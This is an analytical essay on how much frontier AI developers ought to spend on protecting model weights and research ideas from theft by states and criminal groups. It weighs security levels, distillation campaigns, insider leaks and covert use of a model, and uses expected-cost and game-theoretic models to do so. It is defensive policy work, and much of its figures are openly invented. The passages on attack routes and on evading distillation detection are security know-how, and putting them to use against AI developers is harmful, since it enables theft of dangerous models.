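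A chip shortage could prevent runaway compounding but still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is slightly below 1. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. A thief's progress would start very fast and then slow down.

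### How much AI research is automated now

The laboratories' own figures show rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

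These figures probably overstate how much faster research is going. Lines of code measure activity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed in early 2026 by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Models beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Today's models do a growing share of AI research, but they cannot do all of it.

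Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year;
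- the extra research productivity from one more point of capability, which is almost unknown;
- the response of capability to software efficiency, which they put at 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by about 15%. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback is too weak to bring the product above 1.

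The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. The figure for algorithmic efficiency covers only the main training stage. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across all stages grows tenfold a year. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which a gain of 9% per point would exceed. But if AI only doubles productivity, as the top of METR's range suggests, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

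Developers might not notice when feedback crosses the threshold and becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can also be fast without self-amplifying feedback.

### Who expects what

Published views are divided on whether the thief's boost would fade, partly because they address different questions.

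| Source | Question | Answer | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | What is r for chess software? | 0.83 | Fading, weakly |
| Eth and Davidson | What is r for AI software? | About 1 to 4 | Runaway |
| Davidson and Houlden | Would progress accelerate after full automation? | About 60% likely | Runaway, possibly brief |
| Ho and Whitfill | What are the returns after counting chips? | Below 1 | Fading |
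| Cunningham and colleagues | Is today's feedback self-sustaining? | Probably not | Fading, for now |

METR also asked forecasters in 2025 how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 8%. The forecasters may have given low numbers because they doubted that AI would automate research by 2029, and they could still expect runaway compounding once it did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't cover whether progress would then accelerate.

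*State of play of AI progress*, from the newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. It argues that AI is getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at narrow ones, and that software will face much the same constraints as now. It gives no probability for this forecast.

The best single dataset somewhat favors a fading boost after full automation, and taking chips into account strengthens that case, but the most detailed simulation is somewhat against it. So the evidence doesn't show that most forecasters expect the boost to fade.

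The table turns this spread into rough probabilities. It keeps the width of Davidson and Houlden's range, a factor of three above and below the centre, and moves only the centre. Values of r between 0.8 and 1.25 count as a sustained boost because, with p at 0.3, each doubling would then take about as long as the last, to within about 5%. The percentages are rounded to the nearest five.

| Centre of the range for r | Fading | Sustained | Runaway |
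|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.83 (Epoch AI's chess estimate) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.4 (1.2, cut threefold for compute) | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The bottom row is deliberately pessimistic about acceleration, because 1.2 already includes some allowance for chips. Its zero comes from cutting the range off sharply. A more sensible figure would be 5%, leaving 75% for a fading boost. The probabilities also assume a developer that can run fully automated research, which not every thief could do.

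### What a thief lacks

The thief's most obvious shortage is chips. Suppose it has a sixteenth as many as the owner, in line with the national ratio 80,000 Hours gives for China and the United States. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the thief's research would be five to nine times slower than the owner's, depending on whether the penalty for parallel work applies to experiments as well as labour. They assume that software efficiency recently doubled every three months and that full automation would initially make doubling about eight times faster. The owner's first doubling would then take about 11 days, and the thief's would take two to three and a half months.

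The three-month first doubling in the opening table is therefore a reasonable guess for this thief. Four doublings multiply efficiency by 16, so the thief would need roughly the totals of 9.6 to 19.8 months to make up in software for its shortage of chips. The owner would be far ahead by then, but the thief could still be dangerous, because much of the harm depends on what its own models can do.

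In the simple formula, having fewer chips delays runaway compounding but doesn't prevent it, because it lengthens the first doubling without changing r. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, as in the less hopeful of Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the thief's progress also stops at a lower level.

Better software may also help a thief with little computing power less than an owner with a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has multiplied training efficiency by about 2.5 a year for models at frontier scale but by only 1.5 for small ones. Over three years, that is a gain of nearly 16-fold at frontier scale and little more than threefold for small models. A thief who can't afford large training runs would miss much of the benefit of any methods the stolen model discovered.

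A thief who takes only the weights also lacks the owner's workflows, the software and routines through which the model does its research. Google DeepMind says these matter too. Rebuilding them might take months, but this handicap will probably shrink as models improve, because a model that is good at AI research should also be good at writing this sort of software. An insider might steal the workflows along with the weights.

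*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief with a stolen model could build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented research workforce. So a country or company with plenty of chips but few leading researchers would gain the most from a theft.

Clymer and colleagues recommend protection against very well-resourced attackers by the time AI agents can improve rapidly, say within a year, to catastrophic capabilities. The threshold assumes little compute and the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills. But by "little compute" they mean less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. Only a state or a very large company could supply compute near the top of that range, so a model could cross this threshold and still be of limited use to a criminal group.

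Together these handicaps make runaway compounding less likely for a thief than for the owner. Suppose they turned half of the runaway cases into fading boosts, and that the lowest chance of a runaway for a developer is 5% rather than zero. A state that stole a model able to fully automate research would then have a 2.5 to 25% chance of runaway compounding, about a 20% chance of a sustained boost and a 55 to 77.5% chance of a fading one. The halving is a judgement, and nobody has measured it. A criminal group with few chips would have a close to zero chance of runaway compounding.

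### How quickly a stolen copy ages

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it. Meanwhile other developers catch up, and some publish weights that anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that these open models trail the frontier by about four months. A thief who took three months to get a stolen model working would have about one month before a free alternative matched it.

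But the thief may be able to use those four months to pull ahead. The next table compares a thief who starts automated research at once with a rival who starts four months later from an equally good open model. It uses the simple formula and assumes that both have the same chips and that the first doubling takes each of them three months. The entries show how many times more efficient the thief's software is than the rival's.

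| r | 4 months after the theft | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 79 |

If the boost fades, the arrival of open models cancels most of the gain. With runaway compounding, the same four-month head start keeps growing in value, although a ceiling on efficiency would eventually let the rival catch up. The ageing of stolen weights is therefore reassuring only when the boost fades, which was already the less worrying case.

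The four-month lag covers only released models, so a thief who takes an unreleased model also gains the time until its release. The lag could also grow. Open developers might stop publishing their weights, for commercial reasons or because their governments object. They would also find it harder to keep up if leading companies kept their best models for internal use, since nobody outside could then distil them.

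Automated research would also lengthen open developers' lag. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and starts working five times faster, while open developers keep their old pace. The lead then grows by four months every month. After four months the leader is 20 months ahead, and a model stolen then would have no open equivalent for nearly two years.

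## How much theft does the money prevent?

Spending on security lowers the probability of theft. Nobody has measured how much each security level lowers it, so developers have to rely on expert opinion and on what is known about how thieves behave.

### Why nobody has measured it

RAND did not attach a percentage to "likely" when it defined SL1 to SL4. Its newer framework for algorithmic insights also rests on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to answer yes or no on whether each type of attack was feasible for each class of attacker and whether defences could stop it, then converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A feasibility score near 5 therefore means that nearly all the experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would nearly always succeed. Dean (2025) predicted in *Security Forecast* which levels leading American and Chinese projects would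 reach, but those predictions don't show how much theft each level prevents.

Measuring the curve would require a record of successful and failed thefts at developers with different levels of security. There are only a few frontier developers, and they may not know about every theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study of software flaws that attackers had found but vendors had not. On average, 6.9 years passed before an outsider publicly disclosed such a flaw. A theft that used one could be missing from the record for as long as the stolen model mattered.

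Protection probably doesn't rise in proportion to spending, because a thief may need only one of many routes. Suppose there are ten independent routes to the weights, each with a 20% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all has an 89% chance of succeeding. Closing five routes lowers that chance to 67%, and closing four more lowers it to 20%. Closing half the routes therefore provides much less than half the protection, since the first five closures remove 22 percentage points and the next four remove 47.

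The table uses invented figures to show how the levels might compare over two years if a criminal group and a state agency's standard operation each try once to steal the weights. Each attacker has a 15% chance of succeeding against the level designed to stop it. The chance rises to 50% one level below that and 80% at anything lower, and it falls to 5% one level above and 1% two levels above.

| Security level | Chance of theft with no top-priority state operation | Chance of theft if a state also mounts one |
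|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 90% | 98% |
| SL3 | 58% | 92% |
| SL4 | 19% | 60% |
| SL5 | 6% | 20% |

If no state makes the theft a top priority, moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the chance of theft by 38 points, and moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers it by only another 13. If a state does, moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers it by 40 points, more than any other step. The value of SL5 therefore depends mostly on whether a state would rank the weights among its few most important targets, which seems likely for a model that automates research.

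The table may also overstate how well SL4 protects against theft, because it counts only one attempt per attacker. According to RAND, the most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a state aimed five of them at one developer, each with a 15% chance of success, there would be a 56% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would probably be lower, since a defence that stops one attempt will often stop the next.

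### A dispute about the highest level

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed online with a commenter called jbash about whether any developer could stop a determined state from stealing its model weights.

Greenblatt argued that once AI makes AI research ten times faster, a developer would strongly want SL5 for its weights. Soon afterwards it would want similar protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use of the model inside the company. He acknowledged that "ten times faster" could describe progress itself or only the labour that goes into it. If it meant only labour, and something else was holding progress back, complete protection might matter less, but he would still want SL5. He thought developers were not on track for SL5 and expected a scramble.

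Greenblatt defined SL5 as security that gives a Chinese operation among the three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The 15% in the table is the midpoint of the remaining 10 to 20% risk. His figure is a target rather than an estimate of what any real system achieves, and it is more demanding than RAND's definition of SL5. If the threat stayed constant, a developer that met the target would still have a 23 to 43% chance of losing its weights within five years. Greenblatt thought developers might need something stronger than SL5 soon after reaching it.

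Jbash, who said they had worked in formal security, replied that nothing short of not creating the model would give 80% protection for two years. At first jbash thought Greenblatt meant one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall. Greenblatt explained that he meant the year's top three cyberattacks, but jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect a developer to protect a file in regular use for two years.

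Jbash's first reason was that RAND's list of measures didn't cover many standard espionage techniques, and the second was that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain controls it did include. In jbash's experience, organisations that hear what strong security requires tend to refuse, then install something inadequate and treat it as equivalent. Jbash thought adequate security would more or less shut a developer down and let a competitor without it take the developer's place. Jbash would rather prepare for the consequences of theft, but doubted that developers would do this either, because they would have to admit that prevention was likely to fail.

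The two agree that the demanding measures are needed but disagree about whether anyone can make them work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern among their experts. Those who stressed the need for strong security and those who stressed its cost generally accepted each other's point.

Jbash's complaint about missing espionage techniques has some support. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six types of attack to RAND's original 38, and five of them involve surveillance, conversation or former employees. But these additions matter mainly for the theft of ideas rather than model weights.

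Even if jbash is right about how well SL5 works, it could still be worth something. Suppose a top-priority operation succeeded 80% of the time against SL4 and 60% of the time against SL5. The overall chance of theft would fall from 84% to 62%, so SL5 would remove about 22 points instead of 40. The point about inadequate substitutes weakens the case for SL5 more, because a developer that pays for SL5 but ends up with SL4 bears much of the cost without the extra protection.

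### What would settle it

A developer can't feasibly test Greenblatt's target directly. It would have to withstand 14 full-scale test attacks in a row to show with 95% confidence that a top-priority operation succeeds less than 20% of the time. Each test could take years and cost up to $1 billion.

Smaller tests would help if the defenders lost. If a hired team with $10 million stole a dummy file from a prototype SL5 system, that would be strong evidence for jbash, but the team's failure would be little evidence that a state with 100 times the money would fail too. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Specifications for hired attack teams that imitate particular adversaries ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that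 sells such tests.

Governments may already have better evidence, because intelligence agencies presumably know how often other isolated networks have withstood top-priority operations for two years. A summary of those cases would be the closest thing to a measured rate, although it would leave out undetected thefts.

jbash's claim that adequate security would shut a developer down would be easier to test. A developer could put one research team under the SL5 rules for six months and compare its output with that of a similar team. If the rules slowed the team by 10%, the claim would be wrong. If they halved its speed, no competitive company could adopt SL5 alone.

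### Distillation

A thief who cannot get the weights may turn to distillation, the best-documented alternative. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens development and lowers training costs. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk and sent requests through intermediaries that hid the requests' origin.

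The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The general accusation has other support. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, who credits distillation with part of China's rapid progress, though nobody seems to know how large a part.

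Guarding the weights doesn't stop this, because the data leaves as ordinary answers to customers. Five billion tokens, at four bytes each, come to 20 gigabytes, or 1% of a two-terabyte weights file. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $125,000, far less than the $10 million RAND allows for a standard state operation.

The developer can make the answers less useful instead. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggestions, including showing less of the model's reasoning and quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. These measures could also worsen the service for honest customers whom the developer wrongly suspects. The US government promised to act too in spring 2026, but Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that its plan would worry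 Chinese laboratories.

Distillation reduces the benefit of protecting weights because a laboratory that fails to steal them can still distill the model. Suppose stolen weights would save the laboratory ten months of research and distillation would save it four. Preventing the theft would then set the laboratory back by six months rather than ten.

### Ideas carried by staff

A thief can also try to steal the developer's research ideas. The RAND framework that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 is meant to help developers protect those ideas, and covers 44 types of attack. Each of its levels, ISL1 to ISL5, adds further measures to those for protecting model weights at the same level. The main defence is compartmentalization.

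| Level | How staff share ideas | One other measure |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No compartments | Monitoring of key devices |
| ISL2 | Only with teams that need them | Exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Within formal compartments that have lists of authorised people | No personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Within compartments separated by encryption | Strict rules on foreign travel |
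| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | On-site living quarters |

Four properties affect how hard an idea is to protect: how complicated it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their experts worried most about human intelligence (spying through people), which includes bribery, planted employees, and staff who talk too freely.

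Stolen ideas can be worth more than stolen weights to a capable thief, because they apply to every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief with two years' worth of unpublished ideas would still have to train a model, but would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance.

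Protecting weights without protecting ideas could therefore push a well-staffed rival towards recruiting or bribing employees. The money spent on protecting weights would still have some value, because a thief could learn some of the ideas behind the weights by studying them.

### Using the model where it is

A thief might leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the developer's computers. Greenblatt gave the example of a foreign adversary doing weapons research this way. This would suit a thief that is short of chips. If a state with a sixteenth of the developer's computing power diverted 1% of the developer's machines, its own computing power would effectively rise by 16%.

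The SL4 cap on outgoing data would not prevent the theft of research results, since a useful one may be only a few pages long. Full isolation would help more because it blocks remote access, though an insider could still misuse the model. If no customers can reach the model, isolation also stops outsiders from distilling it. These benefits make the high cost of isolation easier to justify than its effect on weight theft alone would.

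### When the weights are still the prize

The alternatives are weakest for a research-automating model that its owner has not released, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. In the earlier example, if the owner kept the model in-house, distillation might save the thief only one month instead of four, for instance because the thief could use only older models. Preventing the theft of the weights would then set the thief back by nine months.

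A thief with plenty of chips but few good researchers would also gain more from stealing weights than ideas, since it could do little with an idea. A stolen copy has another advantage over secret use of the owner's machines, because the owner can't monitor the copy or switch it off. Weight security is worth least for a model already on sale, especially if open models are about to match it.

### Attacks that never happen

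Security can also prevent theft by deterring the thief. A state considering an operation will compare the operation's cost with the value of the weights multiplied by the chance of getting them. If the weights are worth $5 billion to the state and the operation costs $1 billion, the attack stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 20%. A measure that lowers the chance from 21% to 19% would then remove the whole 21% risk, because the state would no longer attack.

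The developer won't know what the weights are worth to the state, so it can't tell exactly where the drop will come. In the next table, the cost is still $1 billion, and every value from $2 billion to $10 billion is equally likely. In the last column, the weights are worth ten times as much. These values are also invented.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that the state tries | Chance of theft | Chance of theft if the weights are worth ten times as much |
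|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 19% | 25% |
| 15% | 42% | 6% | 15% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Lowering the chance of success from 25% to 15% reduces the chance of theft by two-thirds, because the state often decides not to try. In the last column the state always tries, and security helps only by making the attempt more likely to fail. A state that expected runaway compounding would value the weights very highly, so deterrence is likely to be weakest where a theft would do the most harm.

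The money a state spends on an attack may understate what it gives up. RAND thinks that even the most capable states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so attacking a developer could mean giving up another important target. Defences discourage an attack only if the state believes they are good. If a developer keeps them entirely secret, they won't discourage an attack, though they may still stop it. An outside auditor could confirm the level of protection without revealing how it works.

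If two companies have similar models and only one moves to SL5, a state deterred from stealing that company's model can steal the other's and gain much the same capability. The move protects the first company but makes the public hardly any safer. This is another reason for companies to adopt a standard together.

The threat of punishment doesn't have this problem, because a government can apply it to theft from any developer. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority in AI security. But a government can punish a theft only if it finds out who did it, which could take years.

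## What does the expected-cost calculation recommend?

A developer can compare security levels by adding two figures for each one. One is the level's yearly cost, in money and in slower research. The other is the expected loss from theft that remains at that level:

total cost = security cost + (probability of theft × average loss)

The best level of protection is the one with the lowest total. Both figures must be in the same unit, and months of lead is the simplest.

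### Counting in months of lead

A security measure that slows research by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase a four-month lead, the measure has to cut the yearly probability of theft by 1.2 / 4 = 30 percentage points to break even, for example from 40% to 10%. Cutting it from 20% to 5% would save only 0.6 months of expected lead, half of the progress lost.

The table gives the cut in the yearly probability of theft, in percentage points, that a measure must achieve to break even.

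| Slowdown | Theft erases 4 months | Theft erases 6.5 months | Theft erases 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 75 | 46 | 12.5 |
| 50% | Impossible | 92 | 25 |

The last column reflects a claim by Gekker and colleagues that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That column doesn't fit a lead of six and a half months, because a theft can't erase more lead than the owner has. It might fit later, if automated research had lengthened the lead. But if the leader's research ran five times faster, the same rules would also hold back more progress. A 10% slowdown would then lose the leader six months of progress at the old pace every year, and with a 20-month lead the measure would again need to cut the probability of theft by 30 percentage points.

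The calculation should count only the months that protection actually saves. In the earlier distillation example, that was six months rather than ten. A 10% slowdown is then justified only if it cuts the probability of theft by at least 20 percentage points, whereas counting all ten months would suggest that 12 points were enough.

Counting costs in months has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out which rivals gain. A slowdown helps every rival a little, while a theft helps one thief a lot, and the owner may care much more about one rival than the others. Second, the count stops when the thief catches up, so the result is the same whether the thief's progress then fades or keeps accelerating. It also leaves out any harm the thief does without overtaking the owner. Estimating costs in money can account for all of this, but the figures are harder to justify.

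### The same choice in money

Every input in this example is invented, but the probabilities fall within the ranges estimated earlier for a state that steals a model that can fully automate research.

| Outcome after a theft | Probability | Loss ($ billion) | Contribution to the average ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading boost | 75% | 20 | 15 |
| Sustained boost | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Runaway compounding | 5% | 5,000 | 250 |
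| Average | | | 305 |

Runaway compounding is the least likely outcome but accounts for 82% of the average loss.

Suppose the yearly probability of theft is 30% at SL3, 12% at SL4 and 4% at SL5. SL4 costs $6 billion a year more than SL3, and SL5 costs $60 billion a year more than SL4.

| Level | Probability of theft | Expected loss ($ billion) | Security cost above SL3 ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
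|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 30% | 91.5 | 0 | 91.5 |
| SL4 | 12% | 36.6 | 6 | 42.6 |
| SL5 | 4% | 12.2 | 66 | 78.2 |

SL4 has the lowest total expected cost. It removes $54.9 billion of expected loss for $6 billion, so it would still be worth buying at nine times the price. SL5 removes another $24.4 billion of expected loss but costs an extra $60 billion.

SL5 is worth buying only if its 8-point cut in the probability of theft is worth at least $60 billion, which requires an average loss of at least 60 / 0.08 = $750 billion. Let q be the probability of runaway compounding, and assume that any increase in q reduces the probability of the fading case by the same amount. The average loss in billions is then 56 + 4,980q, so the break-even probability for SL5 in this example is about 13.9%. That is near the middle of the earlier range for a state thief, 2.5 to 25%, so we can't tell from the present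 evidence about returns to research whether SL5 is worth buying.

SL4 is worth its $6 billion cost even without runaway compounding. If q is zero, the average loss falls to $56 billion, and SL4 still saves about $10 billion. That result depends on the chance of a sustained boost, because if every theft led to a fading boost, the average loss would be $20 billion and SL4 would save only $3.6 billion. With q at zero, SL4 is worth buying if a sustained boost is at least 7.4% likely.

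### Which inputs change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and shows where SL5 starts to pay.

| Input | Value in the example | SL5 pays if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of runaway compounding | 5% | Above 13.9% |
| Loss from runaway compounding | $5,000 billion | Above $13,900 billion |
| Loss from a sustained boost | $200 billion | Above $2,425 billion |
| Extra yearly cost of SL5 | $60 billion | Below $24.4 billion |
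| Yearly probability of theft at SL4 | 12% | Above 23.7% |

Smaller changes in the assumptions could justify SL5 if they were combined. SL5 would barely be worth its cost if runaway compounding were 9% likely and SL5 cost $40 billion. Making SL5 more effective would not be enough by itself, because only $36.6 billion of expected loss remains at SL4, so even perfect protection would not be worth $60 billion.

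A top-priority state operation would also change the answer. For such an operation, the earlier invented comparison implies a yearly probability of theft of about 37% at SL4 and 11% at SL5. SL5 would then reduce expected loss by about $80 billion and would be worth its cost even if the probability of runaway compounding were 5%. The break-even probability would fall to about 3.5%. Learning of a top-priority operation against it would therefore give a developer a much better reason to buy SL5 than a slightly higher estimate of r would.

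The slowdown matters just as much. Suppose the $60 billion consists of $12 billion for equipment and staff plus a 25% slowdown, which loses three months of progress a year, each worth $16 billion. SL5 would be worth its cost if the slowdown were below about 6.5%. The six-month trial suggested earlier could therefore settle the choice even without better evidence on runaway compounding.

The loss from a fading boost could be smaller than $20 billion, but this hardly matters for SL5. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training and use far more each time the model runs. A thief would still have to pay the running costs, and for large-scale uses such as automated research, those would be most of the total, so stealing the model would save less. But halving the fading loss to $10 billion would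 lower the average only from $305 billion to $297.5 billion.

Even the recommendation on SL4 can depend on whose losses count. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, as in the earlier example, moving to SL4 would save it about $5.5 billion but cost it $6 billion, so the company would stay at SL3. That choice would cost the public nearly $49 billion a year in expected value.

### A ceiling on sensible spending

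The best-known formula for security spending suggests a simple limit. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and L is the potential loss, already multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

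(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the next dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of curves. In the first, S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If β = 1, α = 0.00001, the potential loss is $400,000 and the attack is certain to succeed without more spending, the best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the probability of success. This amount is 25% of the expected loss, the highest share possible when β is 1. Across both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

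In the money example, a developer at SL3 faces an expected loss of $91.5 billion, so the ceiling is about $34 billion. SL4 costs well below that, while SL5, at $66 billion, costs almost double. But the ceiling can be too low for a developer that has already reached SL4. If runaway compounding were 15% likely, the expected loss at SL4 would be about $96 billion, and SL5 would remove $64 billion of it. It would then be worth paying $60 billion to move from SL4 to SL5, although that is 62% of the expected loss.

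The difference comes from Gordon and Loeb's stated assumption that a firm can buy security a dollar at a time, with each dollar helping but less than the one before. SL5 comes in large pieces, and half an isolated building may provide almost no protection. They also assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, a single threat that the firm cannot deter, and one decision with no later chance to adjust. They exclude national assets and catastrophic losses from the model, and say that a firm facing an immense loss would probably be risk-averse and spend more. Applying the 37% rule to a research-automating model would therefore go beyond the limits they set for it.

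The ceiling can also fail for ordinary losses. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built curves that satisfy all the original conditions but make it optimal to spend close to 50% of the expected loss. In the limiting case, spending $100 billion would remove all of a $100 billion expected loss, and the first dollars would remove the most. The best choice is to spend $50 billion, which removes three-quarters of the loss. Willemson then dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve and got examples close to 100%. In these examples, each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all of them are. He notes that Kjell Hausken had earlier found curves that exceed the ceiling, though they were further from the original model.

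*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that two other researchers later proved independently that the ceiling holds if the curve is log-convex. On a log-convex curve, each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a percentage than the last.

Protecting model weights may well break that condition. In the earlier example of ten independent routes to the weights, closing the first route lowers the probability of theft by under 3 points, and closing the last lowers it by 20. Suppose the loss from theft is $100 billion and each route costs $8 billion to close. Closing five routes would cost $40 billion and remove only $22 billion of expected loss, which is worse than doing nothing. Closing all ten would cost $80 billion and remove $89 billion, so the best choice is to spend 90% of the expected loss.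 A developer that compares only neighbouring levels of spending could miss this, because closing one more route can lose money even when closing two more would save it.

Gordon and Loeb also find that more vulnerable information doesn't always deserve more spending, which may be more useful here than the ceiling. In their second family of curves, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on protecting it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the same α, this is the case when the probability of a successful attack is above about 70%, and the firm should also spend nothing when it is below about 10%. If jbash is right that nobody can keep out a top-priority state operation, the weights might be in the upper range, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The decision should depend on how much spending lowers the probability of theft, however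 high that probability is to begin with.

### Attackers who respond

The money example treats the thief's behaviour as fixed. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who decides how many attempts to make after seeing the defences, and found that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's formula gives. The right amount can also jump when the initial vulnerability changes slightly.

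In one of their examples, the prize is worth 10 units to the attacker, and losing it costs the defender 10 units. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and has a 75% chance of success against an undefended system. Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends spending about 1.7 units on defense. At that level, an attacker who responds to the defenses would keep trying and eventually succeed 69% of the time, which brings the defender's expected total cost to 8.6 units. Spending 6.9 units, about four times what the formula recommends, would lower the chance of success per attempt to 9.5%. The attacker would then give up, and the defender's total cost would be 6.9 units instead of 8.6.

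Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out a condition for deterrence. A Stackelberg model is a game in which one side commits itself first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how fast it will find flaws in an AI system and how fast it will repair the damage after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. It doesn't search at all if

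discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × productivity of its search) / cost of its search

In the paper's numerical example, the right-hand side is 4 and both rates start at 1, so the attacker breaks in 50% of the time. Doubling one rate lowers that to 29%, and doubling both deters the attacker.

Majumdar and Chavan had in mind flaws such as harmful prompts, where a repair ends the attacker's benefit. Their model fits stolen weights badly in this respect, because nobody can repair the theft of a file. The closest equivalent to repair is the rate at which a stolen copy loses its value as other developers catch up, and the owner can't raise that rate by spending money. If the copy stayed valuable for 40 months instead of four, the owner would have to find flaws ten times faster to deter the thief.

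Deterrence also isn't always worth buying. With the repair rate fixed, the decision depends on the ratio between the defender's loss and the attacker's gain. If both grow tenfold, the decision stays the same but deterrence costs more. If the world would lose far more than the thief would gain, which seems plausible for a reckless thief with a dangerous model, deterrence is a better purchase. When deterrence is too expensive, the defender may still spend something and accept the remaining risk. In one of their cases, the best policy leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in. They describe their inputs as illustrative, so the condition helps show which factors matter but isn't suited to setting a budget.

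### Defence for each unit of use

A developer can also reduce its exposure by using the model less. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that jointly chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. In this model, wider deployment gives attackers more ways in and makes a breach more damaging. The best level of spending depends on x, the severity of a breach multiplied by the capability of the AI. If x is more than 1, the firm should spend √x − 1 on defence for each unit it deploys, which leaves a breach probability of 1/√x. If x is 1 or less, it should spend nothing.

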